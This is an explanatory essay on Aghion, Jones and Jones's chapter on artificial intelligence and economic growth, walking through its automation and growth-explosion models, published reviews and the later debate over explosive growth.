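# Aghion, Jones and Jones on Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth

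## How the chapter models automation in the production of goods

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* is a work of economic theory about what happens to growth, and to the division of income between workers and owners of capital, as machines take over more of the work that people do. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin F. Jones and Charles I. Jones wrote it for a September 2017 conference in Toronto held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. It came out in 2019 as a chapter of the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*.

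Aghion, of the Collège de France, later shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) credits him and Peter Howitt with the theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products drive older ones off the market. Benjamin Jones teaches at Northwestern University and Charles Jones at Stanford.

The programme for NBER's 2017 conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, covers AI field by field, from trade and privacy to income distribution. Each paper has a discussant, and Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia discussed the one on growth. The conference volume was meant to lay out questions for research, as its subtitle indicates. Aghion, Jones and Jones also call this their primary goal in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

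Aghion, Jones and Jones first ask how growth responds if AI automates more of the production of goods and services. They also ask how to reconcile automation with the roughly constant growth rates and capital share of income in the twentieth century, and whether that constancy should continue. Later in the chapter, they examine the automation of research, the possibility that growth explodes, and the behaviour of firms.

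Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that is at least 200 years old, running from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. This lets them test their model against history. The equations still allow automation to reach every task, so the premise is less restrictive than it may look to readers who expect AI to break with the past.

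### Zeira's model and the twentieth century

The starting point is a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied innovations that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital, and used them mainly to explain why productivity differs so much between countries. Aghion and colleagues borrow the production side in its simplest form. Output depends on a list of tasks, a task being a unit of work needed for production. One unit of labour does one unit of a task until firms automate it, and from then on one unit of capital does. The amounts of all the tasks multiply together, each raised to a fixed exponent, and the exponents add up to one. With capital and labour assigned sensibly, this reduces to

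Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A the general level of technology, and α the combined weight of the automated tasks. In competitive markets α is also the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. Workers get the rest, the labour share.

If the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, output per worker grows in the long run at the rate g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A and α is the weight on capital. Growth exceeds g because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. This effect is stronger when α is larger. If g is 1 percent a year, output per worker grows 1.5 percent a year when α is one third and 3 percent when α is two thirds.

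Automation means a higher α, so it should raise both the growth rate and the capital share. But a great deal of automation has already happened, and both figures were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. In 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed their rough stability among the facts that a theory of growth must explain.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one possible solution in 2016, in which research creates new tasks for people as fast as it automates old ones, so α stays constant. Aghion and colleagues instead keep the set of tasks fixed and change how the tasks combine.

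### Tasks as weak links

Zeira's model multiplies the tasks together, which sets the elasticity of substitution, ε, at exactly one. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ε is one and the price of a task halves, buyers use twice as much of it, so its share of spending stays the same. A task that passes from labour to capital therefore permanently adds its whole share of spending to the capital share.

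William Baumol had described a different pattern in 1967. Where productivity rises fast, as in farming and later manufacturing, prices fall and the sector's share of the economy shrinks. Slowly improving activities, many services among them, take a growing share of spending and so hold back overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. To get it into the model, Aghion and colleagues set ε below one:

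Y = A · (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Tasks are indexed from 0 to 1, X_i is the amount of task i, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ε = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, ε is below one and the tasks are weak links, meaning that each is essential and the scarcest limits output.

Suppose ρ = −1, so that ε is one half, and A is fixed at 1. If every task is done in the amount 1, output is 1. If the amount of half the tasks then grows without bound while the other half stay at 1, output approaches a limit of 2.

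The evidence for an ε below one is fairly good. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti collect it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which builds on the chapter. They cite a survey of estimates with a mean of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and recent studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are upper bounds for ε, because the measured ease of swapping capital for labour includes automation itself. They also note that computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of American private business income that goes to computers as a return on capital fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than the quantity rose, which is what happens when ε is below one.

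### The race between automation and accumulation

Let β be the share of tasks that firms have automated. Spread the capital evenly over those tasks, K/β to each, and the labour evenly over the others, L/(1−β) to each. Output becomes

Y = A · [β^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and if each factor earns what its last unit adds to output, then

capital share / labour share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ

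A higher β raises this ratio, as in Zeira's model, but a higher K/L lowers it because ρ is negative. Aghion and colleagues call these opposing effects a race. As capital accumulates, the output of automated tasks gets cheaper, and its share of spending falls because people do not buy enough more of it to offset the lower price.

With ρ = −1, the ratio is (β/(1−β))² divided by K/L, so numerical examples can easily show how automation (a higher β) raises it and capital accumulation (a higher K/L) lowers it. A is 1 throughout.

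| Share of tasks automated (β) | Capital per worker (K/L) | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 20% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 69% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 36 | 20% | 12.8 | 10.2 |

Automating half of the remaining tasks at once raises the capital share from 20 to 69 percent. Output rises by about half, but the wage falls by about 40 percent. Capital per worker must then rise ninefold to bring the capital share back to 20 percent, and by then the wage is four times its starting level. Whether automation hurts workers in this model depends a good deal on how quickly capital accumulates.

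Contrary to what one might expect, automation in this model also makes labour more effective and capital less effective when ε is below one. The production function can be rewritten as Y = A · F(BK, CL), where B and C convert raw capital and raw labour into effective amounts. With ρ = −1, B = 1/β² and C = 1/(1−β)², so when β rises from 0.50 to 0.75, C rises from 4 to 16 and B falls from 4 to 1.8. The same workers are now spread over half as many tasks, so each of those tasks, which were the scarce ones, gets twice the labour. The same machines must cover more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them. Capital gains from having more uses, but when ε is below one, the loss from spreading it more thinly is larger. When ε is above one, automation makes capital more effective and labour less effective.

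Automation still raises output if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour, because it then shifts tasks from scarce workers to plentiful capital.

Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in American data. They split productivity growth in private business from 1950 to 2023 into the two terms, and the labour term rose by 2.3 percent a year while the capital term fell by 1.0 percent a year. Since machines plainly got better over those decades, the fall in the capital term is hard to explain without something like dilution. The capital term rose in farming and in the computer industry, which Jones and Tonetti attribute to very fast improvement in the machines themselves or to general technical progress.

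### Steady growth with almost everything automated

If firms automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do every year, the automated share of tasks, β, approaches 1 but never reaches it. With θ at 1 percent, people still do 37 percent of tasks after 100 years and 5 percent after 300 years.

In the example with ρ = −1, effective labour grows at 2θ, or 2 percent a year, the same rate as in the chapter's simulation. (For other values of ρ the rate is θ(1−ρ)/(−ρ).) The model then behaves like the textbook growth model, in which effective labour grows at a steady rate and a constant fraction of output goes into investment. Output and capital eventually grow at 2 percent too. In the ratio of the shares, the automation term and capital per worker then both rise by 2 percent a year and cancel out. The result is balanced growth, meaning growth at a constant rate with constant capital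 and labour shares.

The main result of the first half of the chapter is that workers can keep most of national income even when machines do nearly everything. In the simulation, the capital share rises from zero and levels off around one third, leaving about two thirds for workers. The whole labour force is still employed, but in a shrinking fraction of tasks that are essential and expensive. The industries automated by any given date, such as 1990, steadily shrink as a share of the economy, so capital keeps its third only because more tasks are continually automated.

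The capital share of one third follows from the chosen parameters. In the limit, the share equals (s/(g_Y+δ))^ρ, where s is the fraction of output invested, g_Y is the growth rate of output and δ is the depreciation rate. With ρ = −1, investment of 21 percent, growth of 2 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the share is 7/21, or one third. Other plausible parameters would give a different share, but it can level off well below 100 percent without fine-tuning.

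The economist Phil Trammell thinks this model belongs in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory. He explains why in one of two signed reviews of the chapter published by The Unjournal, citing a theorem that Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1961. Roughly, it states that growth can stay balanced only if technical progress acts as though it made workers more effective. Taken literally, this suggests people working ever faster beside unchanging machines, which is absurd. In the chapter's model, machines take over tasks and workers stay as they are, but the equations still take the form that Uzawa's theorem requires.

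### Where the result stops holding

Aghion and colleagues credit Restrepo with working out that the capital share goes to one if the automation rate θ is too high relative to the investment rate. In the numerical example, the threshold is a θ of about 8 percent a year. Above it, effective labour grows faster than investment can build capital, so labour stops being the scarce factor and output grows at 16 percent a year, the rate at which capital can reproduce itself.

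This part of the model also assumes, without explaining why, that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Research effort could determine the pace instead, but Aghion, Jones and Jones acknowledge that β/(1−β) might then grow faster or slower than capital, depending on details that nobody knew how to specify.

The less realistic condition is that A must stay constant, so that automation is the only technical change. Real machines improve after they take over a task. In the chapter's example, the plough gave way to the tractor, the combine harvester and then GPS tracking. If A also grows, the growth rate, the capital share or both will tend to rise over time.

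In one simulation, A grows at 2 percent a year, and the authors choose the path of β to keep the capital share flat for 150 years. Growth then speeds up, at an increasing rate, because with constant shares output grows at g_A + β · g_K, where g_A and g_K are the growth rates of A and of capital. If capital and output grew at the same rate, that rate would be g_A/(1−β), which is Zeira's formula with β in place of α. The simulation therefore brings back accelerating growth without the rising capital share.

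In another simulation, automation switches on and off every thirty years while A grows at 0.4 percent a year. When automation is on, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, and growth and the capital share tend to rise. When it is off, machines keep getting better at the tasks already automated, and the capital share drifts down. At some dates the economy combines a high capital share with slow growth, which looks a little like the United States in the years before the chapter. Aghion and colleagues claim only a superficial likeness, and they note that other parameter values would reverse what happens next in the simulation. Trammell calls the exercise "rather ad hoc", since fluctuations put into a model will naturally come out of it. He would have kept the simple version, in which the capital share rises towards a ceiling, because he thinks the actual capital share has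 risen too.

### Better machines as the missing half

The chapter mentions a neater way to restore balanced growth but leaves it for later work. Growth would be balanced again if better machines raised the effectiveness of capital exactly as fast as automation diluted it. Benjamin Jones took this up with Xiaojie Liu in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), where capital advances both by taking over tasks and by getting more productive at the tasks it already has. Automation raises the capital share and better machines lower it, so balanced growth can occur with automation far from complete. The pace of automation results from firms' innovation instead of being assumed.

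In the earlier example, capital per worker had to increase ninefold to restore a capital share of 20 percent after β rose to 0.75, while output only quadrupled. An economy that invests a constant fraction of its output cannot sustain this, because in the long run its capital grows no faster than its output. But if each machine also becomes 2.25 times as productive, a fourfold rise in capital per worker is enough. Output, capital and the wage then all quadruple, and the capital and labor shares return to their original levels.

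Past growth seems to have needed both the automation of new tasks and better machines for tasks already automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 capital has improved at its tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour has at its own. Yet if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, because weak links soon limit the gains from better machines on a fixed list of tasks. The estimate deserves some caution because Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

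### The fixed saving rate

Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, mainly criticised the chapter's assumption that the economy always saves and invests the same fraction of its output. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, argues that neither of the standard ways of modelling saving supports a constant rate. In models with overlapping generations, young people save out of their wages and old people spend their savings. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so saving falls and less capital gets built. In work with Laurence Kotlikoff and others in 2015, Benzell found cases where this loss outweighs the productivity gain and later generations end up poorer, which cannot happen in the chapter's model.

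The formula for the long-run capital share gives the size of the effect. If the investment rate in the example fell from 21 to 14 percent, capital's share of national income would rise from a third to a half, and long-run output would be a quarter lower, although it would still grow at 2 percent a year. The investment rate might then fall further, since a higher capital share leaves the young with still less to save. How far it would fall depends on who saves. If owners of capital reinvest most of what they earn, Benzell's mechanism is weak and could even work in reverse. The three authors replied to both reviews in February 2023 and said of the reviewers' points, "we agree with them all".

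## When automated research makes growth explode

In the goods model, technology A either stays constant or improves at a rate set outside the model. Aghion and colleagues then make A the product of research and let machines take over research tasks too, such as typing papers, solving equations, running experiments and sequencing genomes.

To keep the algebra short, they assume at first that people alone make goods, so Y = A · L. New ideas come from the idea production function, the equation that turns research inputs and existing knowledge into new ideas:

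Ȧ = A^φ · (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Ȧ is the increase in A per unit of time, and X_i is now the amount of research task i. Research tasks combine in the same way as goods tasks, so they are weak links too. The parameter φ governs how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new ideas. If φ is one, constant research effort produces constant growth. If φ is below one, ideas get harder to find, and the effort needed to sustain a given growth rate rises in proportion to A^(1−φ). Each doubling of A doubles the required effort when φ is zero and multiplies it by eight when φ is −2.

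### One step of automation, or a steady stream

Suppose machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops. Capital keeps growing relative to the number of researchers, S, so the tasks people still do become the bottleneck. The flow of new ideas approaches A^φ · C · S, where C is the same concentration effect as in the goods model. With ρ = −1, raising the automated share of research tasks from 0.50 to 0.75 quadruples C, which has the same effect as hiring four times as many researchers.

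If φ is −2, quadrupling research effort eventually makes technology and income per person 59 percent higher than otherwise, because 4^(1/3) is about 1.59. The long-run growth rate does not change, because new ideas become harder to find as A rises, and this eventually offsets the whole gain in research effort. If φ were exactly one, the same increase in research effort would quadruple long-run growth.

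The result also depends on ε. If ε were one, a single step of automation would permanently raise growth, as in Zeira's model. If ε were above one, research could continue without people, and accumulating capital would usually be enough to make growth explode, even with no further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat an ε below one as the natural case.

If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, C keeps growing and the long-run growth rate of ideas is

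g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)

where g_C and g_S are the growth rates of C and of the number of researchers. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, g_C is zero, so growth in income per person ultimately depends on population growth. Here a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth by crowding into fewer and fewer tasks. With ρ = −1, automation of 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year and φ = 0.2, income per person grows at 2.5 percent a year with no population growth at all.

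The formula holds only if capital grows faster than C · S. Aghion and colleagues mention in a footnote that a φ above zero is enough to ensure this. If the population is constant and φ is negative, the condition fails. Capital then becomes the scarce input to research, and growth fades out even though automation continues. At φ = −2 and g_C = 2 percent, the population would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year for the formula to apply. This limits the cases in which automation can fully replace population growth, at least while people alone make the goods.

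The model also takes the pace of research automation as given. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, finds this incomplete because research automation is presumably itself a result of technological progress. He reports that when the model includes this feedback, growth is explosive for some parameter values, a case missing from the chapter.

### Two kinds of explosion

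Predictions of a "singularity" go back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that improves itself and soon surpasses human thought. Writers have used the word differently, so Aghion and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but remains finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, as predicting Type I.

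Infinite output is physically impossible, but Trammell thinks that objection is irrelevant because exponential growth can't continue forever either. The types are useful for predicting when growth should accelerate and how sharply.

When **all goods tasks are automated**, output becomes Y = A · K, and its growth rate is g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s the investment rate and δ the depreciation rate. Machines can now build machines without workers, so the growth rate rises with A. Suppose a unit of capital initially produces a third of a unit of output a year, investment is 21 percent of output, depreciation is 5 percent and A grows at 2 percent a year. Output grows by 4 percent a year at first, 11 percent after 35 years and 25 percent after 70. This is a Type I explosion. Trammell adds that such an explosion doesn't require A to grow exponentially, because a constant number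 of human researchers would still raise A without limit, even while finding ideas ever more slowly.

When all research tasks are automated but people still make the goods, Ȧ = K · A^φ. Aghion and colleagues explain this case by replacing K with A, which gives Ȧ = A^(1+φ). The growth rate of A is then A^φ, so it rises with A if φ is above zero. If φ is 0.5 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, the first doubling of A takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years, which makes this a Type II explosion.

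The singularity remains when capital is put back into the model. Without depreciation, and with suitable units, the product of the growth rates of ideas and capital is A^φ. Ideas eventually grow faster than capital, so their growth rate must exceed A^(φ/2), which is fast enough to make output infinite at a finite date if φ is positive. If φ is zero or below, automating research alone does not cause an explosion.

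The chapter presents automating research as the stronger case, which is right about the type of explosion but a little misleading about how easily one occurs. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating goods production would robustly and dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

### Explosions with people still at work

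The third example has the most surprising result. Let a be the automated share of goods tasks and b the automated share of research tasks, both below one, and set ε to one. With a constant population and number of researchers, and the exponent on ideas in goods production set to one,

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Ȧ = K^b · S^λ · A^φ

where λ is the exponent on researchers, which does not affect the threshold. There is a Type II explosion if

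[1/(1−a)] · [b/(1−φ)] > 1

The two bracketed terms describe a feedback loop between A and capital. A 1 percent rise in A eventually raises capital by 1/(1−a) percent, the same multiplier as in Zeira's model. A 1 percent rise in capital eventually raises A by b/(1−φ) percent, which is smaller the faster ideas get harder to find. When the product of these two multipliers is above one, each round of the loop produces a larger increase than the last.

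If φ is −2 and the same share of tasks is automated in both sectors, the condition becomes a/[3(1−a)] > 1, which holds when more than three quarters of tasks are automated. The last column of the table keeps the automated share of goods tasks at one third, roughly capital's historical share of income.

| φ | Rise in research effort needed when A doubles | Threshold if a = b | Threshold for b if a = 1/3 |
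|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 2 times | 50% | 67% |
| −1 | 4 times | 67% | none |
| −2 | 8 times | 75% | none |

Where the table shows "none", even complete automation of research would not make growth explode. The result in this example depends heavily on the automation of goods production.

All of this needs ε to be one, because enough capital can then always make up for a fixed amount of labour. With weak links (ε below one), capital's share of spending falls towards zero as capital piles up on a fixed set of tasks, and the loop weakens. If three quarters of goods tasks are automated and ρ is −1, output can never exceed 16 · A · L, whatever the capital stock. Aghion and colleagues require all tasks to be automated for growth to explode when ε is below one. Since the evidence favours an ε below one, the three-quarters threshold should not be read as a forecast.

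### The faulty proof

The published proof of this example has a mistake. In the relevant case, where ideas grow faster than capital, it concludes that the growth rate of A exceeds A^((G−1)/2), where G is the product in the threshold condition. In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the step just before this conclusion as wrong and thanks Trammell for finding the error and supplying a correct proof, so the result still holds.

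One can check the threshold by looking for a path on which K grows as a fixed power of A. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A raised to the power

[b − (1−a)(1−φ)] / (1 − a + b)

This is positive exactly when G is above one. In that case the growth rate rises with A, and there is a Type II explosion. But the published bound is too high. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and φ = 0.5, G is 2, so under the bound the growth rate should rise at least as fast as A^(1/2), but it actually rises with A^(1/4).

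Announcing the two reviews in *Unjournal*, David Reinstein (2023) remarked that referees rarely check proofs this closely and suggested that someone independent verify the new proof. Jones's copy now also links to what he calls an "elegant" proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### The result that the chapter leaves out

The third example implies that fully automating both goods production and research always produces a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell's larger complaint is that Aghion and colleagues never quite state this result, which he thinks could have been the headline.

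The algebra is short. With everything automated, and leaving out depreciation, capital grows at the rate sA and Ȧ = K · A^φ. Dividing one equation by the other shows that K approaches s · A^(2−φ)/(2−φ). Putting this back into the equation for ideas gives

Ȧ = s · A² / (2−φ)

so φ has dropped out of the exponent on A. A very negative φ makes the growth of ideas slower at any given A, but it cannot prevent the singularity. If ideas are growing at 2 percent a year on this path, output becomes infinite 50 years later. The reason is that capital now reproduces itself faster and faster, and this eventually outruns any constant rate at which ideas get harder to find.

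Trammell also objects to the chapter's emphasis on the obstacles to explosive growth. The section on singularities ends with these obstacles, and the conclusion introduces explosive growth as a "(theoretical) possibility" before turning mostly to why it may not happen. He suspects that the authors expected other economists to react badly to models in which machines fully replace people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2023) generally agreed with both reviews in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*. They attributed the chapter's wide scope, which Trammell had also criticised, to its origin in a conference that brought the three of them together.

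### A superintelligence that improves itself

In the last example, growth follows an intelligence explosion. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical. They assume that an AI raises its own productivity at cognitive tasks according to the equation already used for automated research, Ȧ = A^(1+φ). If φ is positive, the AI's intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

Whether output also explodes depends on the physical tasks. If they are essential, which Aghion, Jones and Jones think hardly anyone would dispute, unlimited thinking has only a modest direct effect on the production of goods. Growth still explodes if the superintelligence can also speed up innovation in physical tasks without limit. The example assumes it can, but a footnote considers a fixed ceiling on physical productivity, which would rule out this route to a singularity. The example is best read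 as showing what someone who expects an intelligence explosion must also believe about the physical world.

### What could prevent an explosion

The most direct obstacle to explosive growth is that it may not be possible to automate some essential task. Growth could still be faster than today, but the explosions that depend on replacing labour entirely would not occur.

Ideas may also run out. Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why research gets harder. One is that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of a field, a burden that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge might escape. The other is that the easiest discoveries may come first, in which case an AI would face the same shrinking supply of ideas as people do. In the paper's fishing analogy, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond". The same limit could slow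 an AI's efforts to improve itself.

They present this as an obstacle that can persist even with complete automation. That is true if only research is automated, since a φ of zero or below then rules out an explosion. But Trammell's point about the third example implies that it is not true when machines also make all the goods. The obstacle would then prevent an explosion only if A had a maximum value, and even then output would keep growing exponentially as long as machines could go on building machines.

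Physical law may also limit how much essential inputs can improve. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between Colossus in 1943 and the leading supercomputer of 2016. Power plants improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. This is Baumol's cost disease again, with physical law limiting the inputs that improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues see a warning in the failure of economic growth to accelerate even as computers became so much faster.

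The size of this effect depends on how many tasks see no improvement in productivity. If ρ = −1 and a superintelligence makes productivity infinite in 90 percent of tasks, output rises tenfold with labour and capital left where they are, or a hundredfold if they can all move to the remaining tasks. Output stays finite in both cases, and further growth depends on the last tenth of tasks, but an economy could change enormously before it reached such a limit.

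Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will be a hard limit soon. Resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth. In a version of the model with a fixed resource, an elasticity of one and fully automated production, a resource share of 5 percent makes long-run growth twenty times the growth rate of technology. If technology improved at 1 percent a year, the economy would grow at 20 percent, which is very fast but not explosive. If resources are weak links, however, growth eventually stops.

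### Creative destruction

The remaining obstacle is incentives. In the chapter's appendix, workers choose between manufacturing and research. An innovator earns monopoly profits until the next innovation takes over the market. Each innovation requires a new general-purpose technology to arrive and then a product that uses it. AI raises μ, the average rate at which these technologies arrive, but only people can invent the products.

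Aghion and colleagues let μ go to infinity and conclude that human research falls to zero, because innovators expect to lose their markets too quickly to profit from inventing. With nobody doing the human part of the research, each cycle of innovation takes infinitely long and growth tapers off.

This conclusion does not follow from the appendix's equations. An innovator loses the market only when people invent the next product. If research stopped, the current monopoly would last indefinitely, and the prospect of such a lasting monopoly would draw people back into research. As μ goes to infinity, the condition that determines the amount of research becomes the same as in the appendix's basic model, where innovation needs no separate technology to arrive first. People do research in that model, provided it is profitable to begin with. A higher μ discourages research because it shortens the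 period in which everyone works in manufacturing and profits are higher. But it doesn't eliminate human research, so this mechanism can slow growth but not end it.

Aghion and colleagues qualify this result in two ways. First, growth could again become explosive if AI could invent the products too. Second, they assumed that faster arrival of new technologies costs nothing. If someone had to pay for it, the incentive to do so would disappear along with the human research that makes those technologies useful, and μ would not go to infinity. But they add in a footnote that a superintelligence might generate new technologies ever more cheaply, in which case they expect μ to go to infinity and growth to fall to zero as before.

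## The dispute since 2021 over explosive growth

The chapter sets out the conditions for growth to explode. Since 2021, economists and AI forecasters have argued about whether it will, and how soon. They usually define explosive growth as about ten times today's rate in rich countries, often put at 30 percent a year. An economy growing at 30 percent doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent. This definition is easier to meet than either of the chapter's two types of explosion, because growth that reached 30 percent for a decade or two and then fell back would still count.

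### Labour that can be built

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know whether economics gave any strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. Its researcher Tom Davidson concluded in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that it did not. He starts from the history of world output, whose annual growth first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. The second tenfold rise in the growth rate therefore took far less time than the first.

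Davidson favours explaining the past acceleration of growth by a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when families in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, and income per head has since grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year. If machines could do any job more cheaply than a person, investment could add workers again, and growth should speed up as it did before 1880. The evidence for the early part of this history is thin. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case it stepped up once, around the industrial revolution, and there is no long trend to extrapolate.

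Davidson guesses that there is a better than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a better than one-in-three chance that it then makes growth explode. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century. In an appendix he settles on about 30 percent, but says he might give 15 or 60 on another day. He thinks a slowdown is more likely, at about 40 percent, because slower population growth supplies fewer new researchers. The experts in the growth survey he consulted expected growth of about 2.1 percent a year to 2100, though they were not asked about AI. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* and found it balanced and thought-provoking.

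Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turn the loop into a condition. Suppose machines can do all work. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can add to rises by 1 percent and technology stays the same. A larger economy also does more research, which raises output further. Growth accelerates if

d + λ/(1−φ) > 1

where λ/(1−φ) is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this research term at about 0.32 for the United States in 2020, so d has to exceed 0.68. Copying every factory, machine and AI worker should double output, which would make d equal to 1. Today investment cannot produce workers, so d is only capital's exponent, about one third, and the sum falls well short. The condition is really the chapter's threshold for an explosion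 with people still at work, rearranged. Erdil and Besiroglu's contribution is to put numbers on both terms.

They also argue that growth could explode without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that hardware able to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output in such workers and other capital could then grow by 30 percent a year. But this calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and it depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, the argument fails at 2023 prices, though it would hold after about eight years of falling hardware costs.

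Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but gave up in the 1840s after decades of smuggling. On natural resources, they calculate that the world could use about a thousand times more energy and build on about a hundred times more land. Growth of 30 percent a year would use up a hundredfold margin in about 18 years.

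They find it more plausible that AI will automate tasks slowly, over many decades. They use weak links to argue that growth could eventually surge, the opposite of the chapter's result. The last tasks to be automated are the tightest bottlenecks, so if machines take over 1 percent of the original list every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end. In the chapter, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left and growth never surges.

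Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even, but they describe this estimate in two different ways. Their introduction presents it as the chance that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen this century, while their discussion presents it as the chance of explosive growth given AI that can do nearly all work. Both estimates can hold only if such AI is almost certain to arrive.

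Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely explosive growth is, but they fill one gap in the chapter, which assumes the pace of automation rather than explaining it. In one of their models, robots that can do any job exist from the start but cost too much to build. As wages rise, building them eventually becomes profitable, and from then on capital can replace labour. Full automation can therefore happen without a sudden advance in AI, as long as machines can do all work at some price and wages keep rising. This leaves open how long it would take.

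### The case for slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year from 1950 to 2023. With ε at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would by itself raise the labour term in their accounts by 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.3 percent in the data. That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at the tasks they kept, or to other kinds of progress. Nearly all productivity growth must then have come from automation.

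Without new automation after 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. Better machines would then hardly have raised output, which explains the 87 percent loss of productivity growth in their calculation.

To estimate the automation rates, ChatGPT listed the tasks in each industry and marked which ones machines had taken over in each decade. Jones and Tonetti check what happens if these estimates are twice the true rates. Machines then improve faster than people by only 0.1 percentage points a year, down from at least 3.6, and most of the historical result disappears. By comparison, lowering ε to 0.1 still leaves 57 percent of growth depending on new automation.

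For the future, Jones and Tonetti begin with a simple formula. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and becomes free and unlimited overnight, while everything else stays put. These tasks stop being a constraint, and output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. At ε = 0.5 the exponent in the formula is one, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The table shows the same calculation for larger parts of the economy.

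| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, the cognitive half | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except one-twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. Even so, if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In their other projection, the whole economy automates and improves as fast as the computer industry has, and every task is eventually automated. Income then becomes infinite around 2060. They call this explosion notably slow, which is fair compared with Silicon Valley's expectations, but people now in school would still be of working age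 when it happened.

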